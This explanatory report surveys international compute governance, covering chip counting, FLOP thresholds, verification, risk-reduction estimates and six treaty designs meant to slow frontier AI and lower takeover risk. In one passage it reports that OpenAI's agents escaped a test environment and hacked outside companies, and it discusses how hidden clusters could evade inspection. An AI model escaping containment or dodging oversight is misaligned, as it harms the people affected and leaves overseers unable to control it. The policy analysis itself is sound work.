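# International compute governance: what enforcement requires and when it makes AI safer

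## What is compute governance?

Compute governance is the use of rules about computing hardware to influence how companies and governments develop and use AI. "Compute" means the processing that computer chips do to train, test or run an AI system. Governments already practise compute governance in several forms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists public spending on national supercomputers, bans on selling certain chips to rival countries, and duties to report very large training runs. International compute governance is the narrower practice of states agreeing to limit or monitor the chips used for the most capable AI systems. No such agreement was in force at the end of November 2026.

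### Chips, data centres and FLOP

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which contain very large sets of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights as it processes huge quantities of text, images or other data. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, each called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, and a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second. Legal texts use both quantities, which are easy to confuse.

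An AI chip is a processor designed for this kind of arithmetic. The usual example is Nvidia's H100. Analysts often measure a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that could do the same work. The processors in phones and office computers do not count as AI chips. A large training run would take far too long on one chip, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster and house it in a data centre. According to Sastry and colleagues, a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud division would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

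The compute of a training run follows from the hardware by multiplication:

FLOP used = number of chips × rated speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × running time in seconds

A US executive order of October 2023 required reporting for clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second and for training runs larger than 10^26 operations. At full speed, a cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters reach only part of their rated speed, so a few weeks is more realistic. A larger run needs more chips, faster chips or more time, so a limit on chips also limits training.

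Training a model with more FLOP improves its capability fairly predictably. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. Researchers have found that loss L falls with training compute C roughly as a power law, L = a × C^(−b), where a and b are constants for a given type of model. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. That is an 11% improvement, and the next 11% requires another tenfold increase. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI models doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference with bigger budgets and bigger clusters.

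However, loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill improves suddenly. Some researchers attribute these jumps to tests that give no credit for near misses. The constants in the power law also change when someone finds a better method. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on careers and AI risk, compares a compute limit to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones and reportedly used a fraction of the compute.

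### Training, inference and experiments

Training produces or improves a model. Training starts with pretraining, a long pass over general data, and continues with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which improve the model's performance on chosen tasks. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time a chatbot replies. A single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a service with millions of users needs thousands.

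Developers also use compute for experiments, testing ideas in many smaller runs before they commit to a large one, and they use models to generate training data for the next model. Capabilities R&D compute is the total compute used to make AI systems more capable, whether through experiments, data generation or training.

How the total divides depends heavily on whose chips are counted. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division that put inference at 80 to 90% of the work, but such estimates include search engines, translation and voice assistants. The split may be quite different at a frontier AI company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which such a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D and 19% for serving customers, with the rest going to safeguards, other research and idle time.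 If these percentages are roughly right, a rule that covered only the largest training run would miss much of what makes the next model better.

Automation makes these categories even harder to separate. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. When an agent writes the code for an experiment, the chips are technically doing inference, but the purpose is to build a stronger model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore sorts compute by purpose into AI R&D, safety research, and inference for outside customers.

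### Why compute is easier to control than the rest of AI

The standard argument, which Sastry and colleagues made in February 2024, is that states can govern compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. One can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes, and its builder needs permits and a power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellite images show the building but not the work inside it, and most large data centres hold general-purpose computers. A determined state could also put a data centre underground.

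Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and because capacity used for one job is unavailable for another. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, look up their speed, memory and connections, and calculate their total capacity the same way the owner does. In the supply chain, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

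The other ingredients of AI are much harder to govern than compute. Anyone can easily copy a dataset, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Algorithms are ideas, and in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to one of them, the RSA encryption method. Skilled people have rights of privacy, association and thought that rightly limit state control over them, and nobody can reliably measure how much a given researcher contributes. Finished models can be copied like data, and a thief who has the weights can run them on modest hardware that is very hard to find. Sastry and colleagues therefore want to regulate development as well as use, so that a rule can take effect before a dangerous model exists.

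Counting chips does not reveal what they have computed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses that problem with the first detailed technical scheme for verification, which means establishing whether parties keep to the rules. The precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a country is enriching uranium for power stations or for bombs, even though the same centrifuges can do both.

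In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips and confirm that retraining from the transcript would have produced the snapshots. Chip-producing countries track every chip they make, so that nobody can build a cluster that inspectors can't sample. Shavit presented the design as a list of open problems. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and the scheme would not cover small training runs on consumer hardware.

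### Reporting rules, export controls, company limits and agreements

Debates about compute often run together four policies that differ in who is bound and who does the checking.

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which some rule applies. Reporting thresholds are set in national or regional law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as one "with systemic risk". The 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Crossing a reporting threshold brings duties, such as notifying the government or sharing safety test results, but does not make the model illegal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) treats training compute as a first filter for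 finding models that might pose a high risk. It also describes a dispute over whether to count only pretraining compute or also compute used for later improvement and inference. Either way, lawmakers have to keep revising the threshold, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer FLOP.

With export controls, one country decides what another may buy. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI and advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese organisations, and it updated the rules a year later. China did not consent to the rules and responded with export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. The American rules do not limit what American developers may train or how Chinese companies may use the chips they obtain, whether by purchase or smuggling. Shavit suggested that if the two governments could agree on permitted uses and verify them,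 some of the restrictions might become unnecessary.

A company can drop its voluntary limits whenever it wants. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours explains why competition discourages pausing. A developer that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If its competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, the same pause might put it several months behind, and the gap would keep widening until the pause ended.

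International compute governance proper begins when states agree to limits on themselves and let others check that they comply. A compute regime consists of such an agreement and the bodies and methods that carry it out. Scholefield and colleagues report the usual reasons for governing compute internationally: the hardware supply chain is global, the harms would cross borders, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

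*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be good to start a slowdown with American regulation, without waiting for a treaty, and extend it abroad later, partly because Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to learn from and steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. An American slowdown would therefore also slow China somewhat. But this effect depends on China being behind, and on these figures an American standstill of much more than a year would probably put Chinese developers in front, so a longer delay needs China's agreement.

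### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pacing means deliberately delaying the development of AI systems of a given capability. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for this, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They worried that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun human understanding and control. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had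 escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He called that delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

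Adler also wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place, and states that made an agreement would face the same demand. Enforcement means verification plus the measures that prevent, stop or punish violations. At best, it could secure a delay. Whether the delay makes people safer depends on what they do with it and on what new dangers the agreement creates. Most estimates are mainly about the danger of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Would an enforced agreement on compute make a takeover less likely, and by how much?

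## What do comparative analyses assume about delay and risk?

The most direct published answer is in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. Its "AI Acceleration Tradeoff Model" (February 2026) lists estimates of how long different policies would delay transformative AI and how much they would change existential risk. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The model lists international compute governance as delaying transformative AI by 0.5 to 1 year and reducing existential risk by 1 to 3 percentage points, with the verdict "net positive if enforceable". A 2-point reduction would lower a 20% risk to 18%.

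The same table has rows for export controls, regulation and a one-year moratorium. Whether it can be used to rank these policies depends on where the numbers come from.

### How the Longterm Wiki's figures arise

The wiki assumes that each year of delay removes 2 to 4 points of risk if readiness for transformative AI is very low. It also assumes that competition offsets part of any slowdown. If American companies stop for a year while Chinese companies carry on, the world may reach a given capability only a few months later. The wiki multiplies the nominal slowdown by the share that remains after competition: 0.8 to 1.0 for a globally enforced slowdown, 0.5 to 0.8 for a deal among the major powers, and 0.2 to 0.5 for one country acting alone.

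The risk saved is then the nominal delay times the competition multiplier times the points saved per year. For a nominal slowdown of one year, the multiplication gives these results:

| Who slows down | Delay that survives | Risk saved |
|---|---|---|
| Every country, with enforcement | 0.8 to 1.0 years | 1.6 to 4.0 points |
| The major powers | 0.5 to 0.8 years | 1.0 to 3.2 points |
| One country | 0.2 to 0.5 years | 0.4 to 2.0 points |

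The row for the major powers almost exactly reproduces the published 1 to 3 points, so the wiki's entry for compute governance in effect describes a one-year slowdown agreed between the United States, China and perhaps a few others. A one-year moratorium belongs in the row that matches its membership, and national regulation belongs in the bottom row. Export controls fit the scheme badly because they slow other countries rather than the one imposing them. The ranges also overlap a good deal. A one-country moratorium at the top of its range would save twice as much as a major-power agreement at the bottom of its range.

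The estimated saving of 1.0 to 3.2 points assumes that the regime exists. The same site gives a 10 to 25% chance that a meaningful one will exist by 2035. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together (1.0 × 0.10 and 3.2 × 0.25) reduces the expected saving to about 0.1 to 0.8 points, before subtracting any downsides.

These inputs are judgements, because nobody has measured how much a year of delay to transformative AI reduces risk. The numbers are also unlikely to change soon, because the site is marked as not actively maintained since May 2026. Its publisher, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it would keep its main software running but do no new research. The wiki's figures are useful as a clear claim to test, but they are not evidence that the claim is true.

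### Comparisons that start from a higher risk

Other published comparisons put the value of a year of delay far higher. Lifland and colleagues give a worked example for the AI Futures Project, with numbers offered "for the sake of example", in which a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Takeoff here means the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If outside assessors estimate the risk each American company is running and the government caps it, the chance of takeover in the example falls to about 40%, with the United States still ahead of China. That is a reduction of 35 percentage points for roughly a year of delay, the time the project thinks a rival would need to catch up.

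The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a simulation around this example with two countries, one six months ahead of the other. Each country's AI programme creates danger both by keeping models of a given capability in use, month after month, and by training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers for every later model. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race.

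| Measure | Source | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government caps each company's assessed risk, rival stays behind | Lifland and colleagues | 75% | about 40% |
| Both countries pause for 12 months | Gan | 80% | 27% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | Gan | 80% | 7% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | Gan | 80% | 29% |
| Only the leader limits capability research to 5% of its compute and gives safety 25% | Gan | 80% | 41% |
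| Only the leader uses older models for its AI research | Gan | 80% | 87% |
| Only the leader caps its monthly risk | Gan | 80% | 97% |

A mutual pause of one year lowers the risk by 53 percentage points here, compared with 2 to 4 in the Longterm Wiki. Much of the gap probably comes from the starting estimates, since someone who thinks catastrophe is 75% likely has far more risk to remove than someone who thinks it unlikely. The fall from 75% to 40% is a 47% cut, and the same proportional cut to a 10% risk would remove about 5 points, which is close to the wiki's range. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also started from a high estimate. He put the risk of takeover at about 45% on roughly the present course and 7% under a strong international agreement, though he has since narrowed that gap. Reductions calculated from a high starting risk therefore don't apply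 for a reader who thinks the starting risk is low.

The simulation also does not independently confirm the AI Futures Project's example, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the model would match the example's 40% risk. A probability P corresponds to an accumulated hazard H through P = 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% risk means H = 1.39. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36. That leaves 1.39 × 0.36 = 0.50, or a probability of 39%, and the danger of running the existing models during a one-year pause raises the probability to 40%. Gan calls the results a scenario, not estimates of catastrophe risk.

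Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that no one has measured this productivity, or how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The paper also shows that the risk depends heavily on how a company spends the extra time. In one strategy, the company first puts all of its compute into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its stock of chips has kept growing, development takes a smaller share of them and the rest can continue safety research. With at most a year of delay, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, even though the calculation assumes that safety research is less productive than in the tuned model. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. From the same starting risk, a year's delay might therefore leave a risk of 40% or 8%, depending on how the company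 uses its chips.

The value of a year's delay also depends on when it comes, which a single figure for "points per year" doesn't reflect. Lifland and colleagues argue that extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. They add that a fixed limit on the share of compute used for capability research gains most of its time early.

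### Rivals can do worse than cancel a slowdown

The Longterm Wiki's competition multiplier always lies between 0 and 1, so competition can shrink the benefit of a slowdown but never turn it into a loss. Gan's results contradict this in both directions.

In the model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces risk by 51 points, compared with 53 for a mutual pause. That is a multiplier of 0.96, well above the wiki's range of 0.2 to 0.5 for one country. The leader's ideas initially account for 81% of the follower's progress, so once the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. An agreement therefore matters mainly for delays of more than a year, as it does on ChinaTalk's figures.

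Other one-sided rules can also increase risk when a rival is racing. Gan finds that if a government caps the monthly risk its own companies may run, the total risk falls from 75% to 65% without a rival but rises from 80% to 97% with one. The cap slows the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most capable, and the less careful follower catches up then. A rule that companies must use older models for their AI research increases risk for the same reason. If Lifland and colleagues are right that late months are the most valuable, they are also the months a country can least safely take by itself, which is a better argument for an international agreement than anything in the wiki's table.

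Gan's figures for a mutual pause depend heavily on an assumption about how the danger ends. In the main version, it ends for everybody as soon as one country completes the takeoff, for example because that country uses its AI to prevent catastrophes elsewhere. In another version, each country's programme remains dangerous until that country has completed its own takeoff, and a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%. The risk is higher because the follower, which in the model learns about safety at half the leader's rate, must still go through its own takeoff. In this version, an agreement that bought time without improving the follower's safety work would achieve almost nothing.

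The model also gives a rough estimate of what export controls might do. Gan represents restrictions on hardware by halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. If the leader still pauses for only 12 months, the risk falls from 29% to 28%. If the leader uses the longer lead to pause for longer, the risk falls to 24%. Halving the flow of ideas from leader to follower, as better security might do, lowers the risk to 18% if the leader also extends its pause. In both cases, most of the reduction depends on the longer pause. These figures leave out the cost of the restrictions and whether anyone could make them work.

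None of these comparisons estimates the effects of limiting the number of chips. In Gan's model, each country's compute keeps doubling every six months while development is halted, because the agreement restricts how companies use their chips but not how many they own. An agreement that also slowed the growth in chips could do better than he estimates, or worse if it provoked states into building secretly.

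### A formula for the net effect

An estimate that can come out negative needs two things that the Longterm Wiki's multiplication lacks: the danger that a working regime creates, and the danger that a failed attempt leaves behind. Including them gives

net change = p(dk − h) − (1 − p)f

The result is in percentage points, and a positive number means that total risk falls. The delay term d already includes the competition multiplier, so it measures only the delay that remains after accounting for rivals' actions.

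| Term | Meaning | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that states enforce a regime they attempt | "Could the chips be found and counted?", "What has the enforcement of chip export controls shown?", "Could inspectors tell what the chips are used for?" and "Why would states join, and what would deter cheating?" |
| d | The delay in years | "Could a compute limit delay frontier AI by a year?" |
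| k | The points of risk saved per year of delay | "How much would a year of delay reduce the risk?" |
| h | The points of risk that a working regime adds | "When would a compute regime increase the risk?" |
| f | The points of risk that a failed regime adds | "When would a compute regime increase the risk?" |

The wiki's calculation is the special case in which h and f are both zero. An attempt at a regime then cannot do harm, and even a slim chance of enforcement makes it worth trying. But suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that the delay would reduce risk by 2 points (dk = 2), that a working regime would add half a point, and that a failed one would add a full point. With an even chance of enforcement, the attempt yields an expected gain of a quarter of a point (0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1). With a one-in-four chance, it yields an expected loss of nearly 0.4 points (0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 1). The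 verdict "net positive if enforceable" fits both cases, but a government has to decide before it knows whether enforcement will succeed.

The wiki's 10 to 25% combines the chance that states try with the chance that they succeed, so it should not replace p, which is the chance of success if they try. The difference matters because trying and failing results in a loss of f, while never trying results in no gain or loss. Someone forecasting the next ten years needs the combined figure, but a government considering whether to open negotiations needs p, which could be much higher.

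The formula includes only changes in the risk of catastrophe, but delay has other drawbacks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) evaluates the timing of superintelligence by its effects on people who are already alive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine. Although his models allow for progress in safety research during a delay, their results often favor accepting even a high chance of catastrophe. Someone who shares his premises could therefore oppose a compute regime while agreeing that it would lower the total risk.

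## What would an international compute regime restrict?

What an agreement forbids affects both how likely states are to be able to enforce it and how much delay it would cause. Published designs range from a duty to announce large training runs to a ban that could last for decades. They differ in what they count, who checks compliance and what developers may still do.

### Declarations and audits

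The mildest agreement would require states to declare large training runs before they start and let foreign observers follow them, without limiting their size. Some governments have already placed reporting duties on their own developers, and this agreement would extend those duties to the international level.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, show what a declaration could contain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty requires developers to report the training code, the training data and the expected number of FLOP before a training run. Staff of an international body can study the data under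 supervision and ask for copies of the model at any stage. The draft also lets inspectors refuse the run, which a monitoring-only agreement would not. Scher and colleagues see transparency measures as a first step toward their full agreement, because arms control has usually advanced in stages.

Monitoring alone does not slow AI development. Larsen and Dean point out that a policy does so only if it reduces an input, such as compute or labour, or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. The delay term in the formula for the net effect is therefore close to zero unless governments act on what they learn. The case for monitoring is that almost every stricter rule needs it. Larsen and Dean add that competitors could trust a company that says it is slowing down if an auditor had verified its figures. They also say lawmakers could write a mandatory limit faster if companies had already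 tested the method.

The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 goes further by letting developers continue only if they pass audits. It doesn't specify a compute threshold in FLOP. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold, decide how to count compute and revise both over time. Public auditors would repeatedly examine models above the threshold during development, with access to some or all of their internal workings. The institutes could also demand a safety case, in which the developer uses several kinds of evidence to prove that the risk stays below a stated level. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms would check the developer's security and management.

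The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It would need both the United States and China to join, and it has no end date. Developers could train freely below the threshold and continue above it as long as the auditors were satisfied.

Other treaty proposals do set numerical thresholds, which Scholefield and colleagues found are generally lower than those in European and American law. Miotti and Wasil would start regulating at 10^21 FLOP, Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25, ten thousand times the lowest figure. Some proposals add further tiers. Tolga Bilge's draft would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit anyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international laboratory.

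Their own review shows that auditors would have a difficult job under this design. Small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. An institute that wanted to stop a training run might also struggle to justify it with test results. A model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that scores well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

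Countries would also find it hard to trust each other's tests. The most sensitive tests require security clearance, so each institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The United States would then have to accept China's audits of Chinese models, and vice versa. The British and American institutes have jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their countries are close allies.

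### Slowing development

Larsen and Dean's November 2026 proposal restricts what companies do with their chips but does not limit the size of any single training run. From January 2027, a company could use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities R&D, including in-house inference for that purpose. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work, as would customer conversations that the company later trains on. Counting those conversations raises the capabilities share in their illustrative breakdown from 64% to 66%.

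If the company reduces its capabilities share to 20%, it could raise the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%, and the shares for other research and for safeguards against misuse from 4% to 11% each. The company can keep buying chips and selling access to its existing models, so a cap on the capabilities share costs it much less revenue than a shutdown would.

The proposal is written for companies, with an independent auditor to check their figures. States could adopt it through a treaty requiring each to impose the same cap on its own developers. Lifland and colleagues designed similar limits for American regulation and think their versions are promising for international use with some changes.

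Because the cap is a percentage, the compute it allows grows with the company's total compute. Lowering the share from 64% to 15% divides capabilities compute by about 4.3. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for whole countries, its capabilities compute returns to the original level after a little over a year. Larsen and Dean think the cap would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to establish a more durable regime. They published quickly and have little confidence in any particular detail. They also warn that their basic auditing method would not be robust enough once companies had a strong reason to cheat.

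One durable regime they suggest is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In Gan's summary, Washington and Beijing reach an agreement in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt work on more advanced AI in 2035, once it matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. Research becomes transparent. Lui (2026) adds in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that the plan begins with checks that chips are running only permitted models and later moves on to supervised training.

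Plan A therefore sets its limit by what AI can do. Scher and colleagues would also prefer a limit on capabilities, but they settled on FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Two governments that intended to stop at the level of top human experts would have to decide whether to allow another training run without knowing whether the resulting model would exceed that level.

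Plan A puts the international agreement before any serious domestic regulation. A few weeks later, the AI Futures Project questioned that order and suggested starting with American rules. Gan argues that if both countries' compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause, so a country that secretly resumed development could reach the frozen frontier much faster at the end of the pause than at the beginning.

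### Stopping frontier training

A "hardwired pause" would put the restriction into the chips themselves. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed this in a working paper in early October 2026, and two of them explained it to the magazine Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

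The design relies on a physical difference between running a model and training one. During inference, data passes through the weights in one direction and the weights stay the same. Training also needs a pass in the opposite direction, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that only training needs, so even a large number of these chips would be of little practical use for making a new frontier model. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (by group members Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday; published in English by Mint) mentions an even more restrictive type, with the weights of a single approved model built into the circuit. Chips of this second type already exist. They have limited commercial appeal because developers replace their best models so often, but a pause on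 new models would remove much of that drawback.

The group's plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause if each can verify the other's compliance. Ideally, other countries would join. The pause would last ten years or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Customers could keep using approved models throughout. Scientists who need training-capable chips could use them in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where they would have to declare their work and do it openly.

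The plan has no FLOP threshold because it mainly targets very large training runs. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. Someone who trains a small model on one computer might escape notice, but the model would not advance the frontier.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that governments could stop the production of a whole class of chips because so few companies are involved. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. If a dangerous model comes to require less compute, simpler chips from a smaller factory would be enough, and that factory would be easier to hide. Governments would also have to track the manufacturing equipment.

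*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that new chips typically take years to design and manufacture, and longer still to replace existing ones. During those years, the pause would depend on inspecting chips that can still train models. The paper also describes another hardware restriction, which would limit a chip's connections outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte per second so that nobody could combine chips into a large cluster. Chips with this limit do not exist yet, and developers are already finding ways around slow connections. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds.

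Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and a pause may not last unless someone first makes a reasonably complete count of existing chips. More efficient training would make cheating easier to hide. Companies whose models were approved when the pause began could become monopolists, so governments would have to regulate them. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher in the group, told Nautilus that the hardest part may be political will.

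The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI is stricter because it limits the size of training runs, where owners may keep their chips, and what researchers may study. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The authors chose this limit together with their FLOP thresholds, so that illegal training outside the monitored sites would be too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s have a combined rated speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At half that speed, the thresholds work out as follows:

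| Size of training run | Rule | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed | About 15 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 15 days to 4 years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned | About 5 months |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | About 4 years |

A small unmonitored cluster could exceed the reporting threshold in about two weeks, but it would have to run continuously for years to reach the threshold for the general ban. Illegally improving an existing model would take only months, so the ban on improving models is the weaker of the two.

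The general ban would stop development well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. If Astra's 100,000 chips were only as fast as H100s and ran for four months at 40% of their rated speed, they performed about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, 400 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will make future models of the same size more capable. Their precedent for limits below what states already have is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

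Only an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could permanently change the treaty's rules, and only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve it in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. The treaty would also restrict research that advances general AI capabilities or makes violations harder to detect.

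People could still use existing AI models, and the technical body could exempt activities such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the general ban's threshold. The authors want as many countries as possible to join, because they expect a deal between only the United States and China to hold just until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, could not easily sign, so they suggest an arrangement like the one under which it accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. One possible condition for lifting them is years of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

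Scher and colleagues list many drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the surveillance of chips and researchers. Their numbers are best guesses, and they concede that no government is yet willing to sign. They also worry about breakout time, the time a state that leaves or violates the agreement would need to build the forbidden system. Because the agreement lets countries keep their chips, that time might be short. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend it to a decade or more, but people would then lose the use of existing AI as well.

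The design also depends on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026), which sets out a very similar plan, would permit inference because existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers created a system that was catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to monitor inference too, including on any small cluster able to run it. Scher and colleagues say governments would have to do the same for AI that can do much of the work of AI research, since it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. OpenAI's claims about how much work its agents already do suggest that AI could soon reach that point.

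The six designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it limits | Who is bound | Who runs it | Duration | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Nothing, but states declare large training runs | Member states | Observers from other states or an international body | Until stricter rules replace it | All training |
| Conditional treaty | Training above a threshold, if auditors find unacceptable risk | States, including the US and China | AI safety institutes | No end date | Training below the threshold, and above it after audits |
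| Cap on capabilities R&D | 15% of each company's compute | AI companies, or states by extension | Independent auditors | From January 2027 until a more durable regime | Serving customers, safety research, buying chips |
| Plan A | Development beyond the level of top human experts | US and China | Inspectors who audit data centres | Agreement in 2029, pause from 2035 to 2040 | Training in audited clusters |
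| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | US and China, ideally others | Governments that control the chip supply chain | Ten years or more | Inference on approved models, declared research |
| MIRI's treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, some research | As many states as possible | Executive Council and technical body | Possibly decades | Existing models, small or approved training runs |

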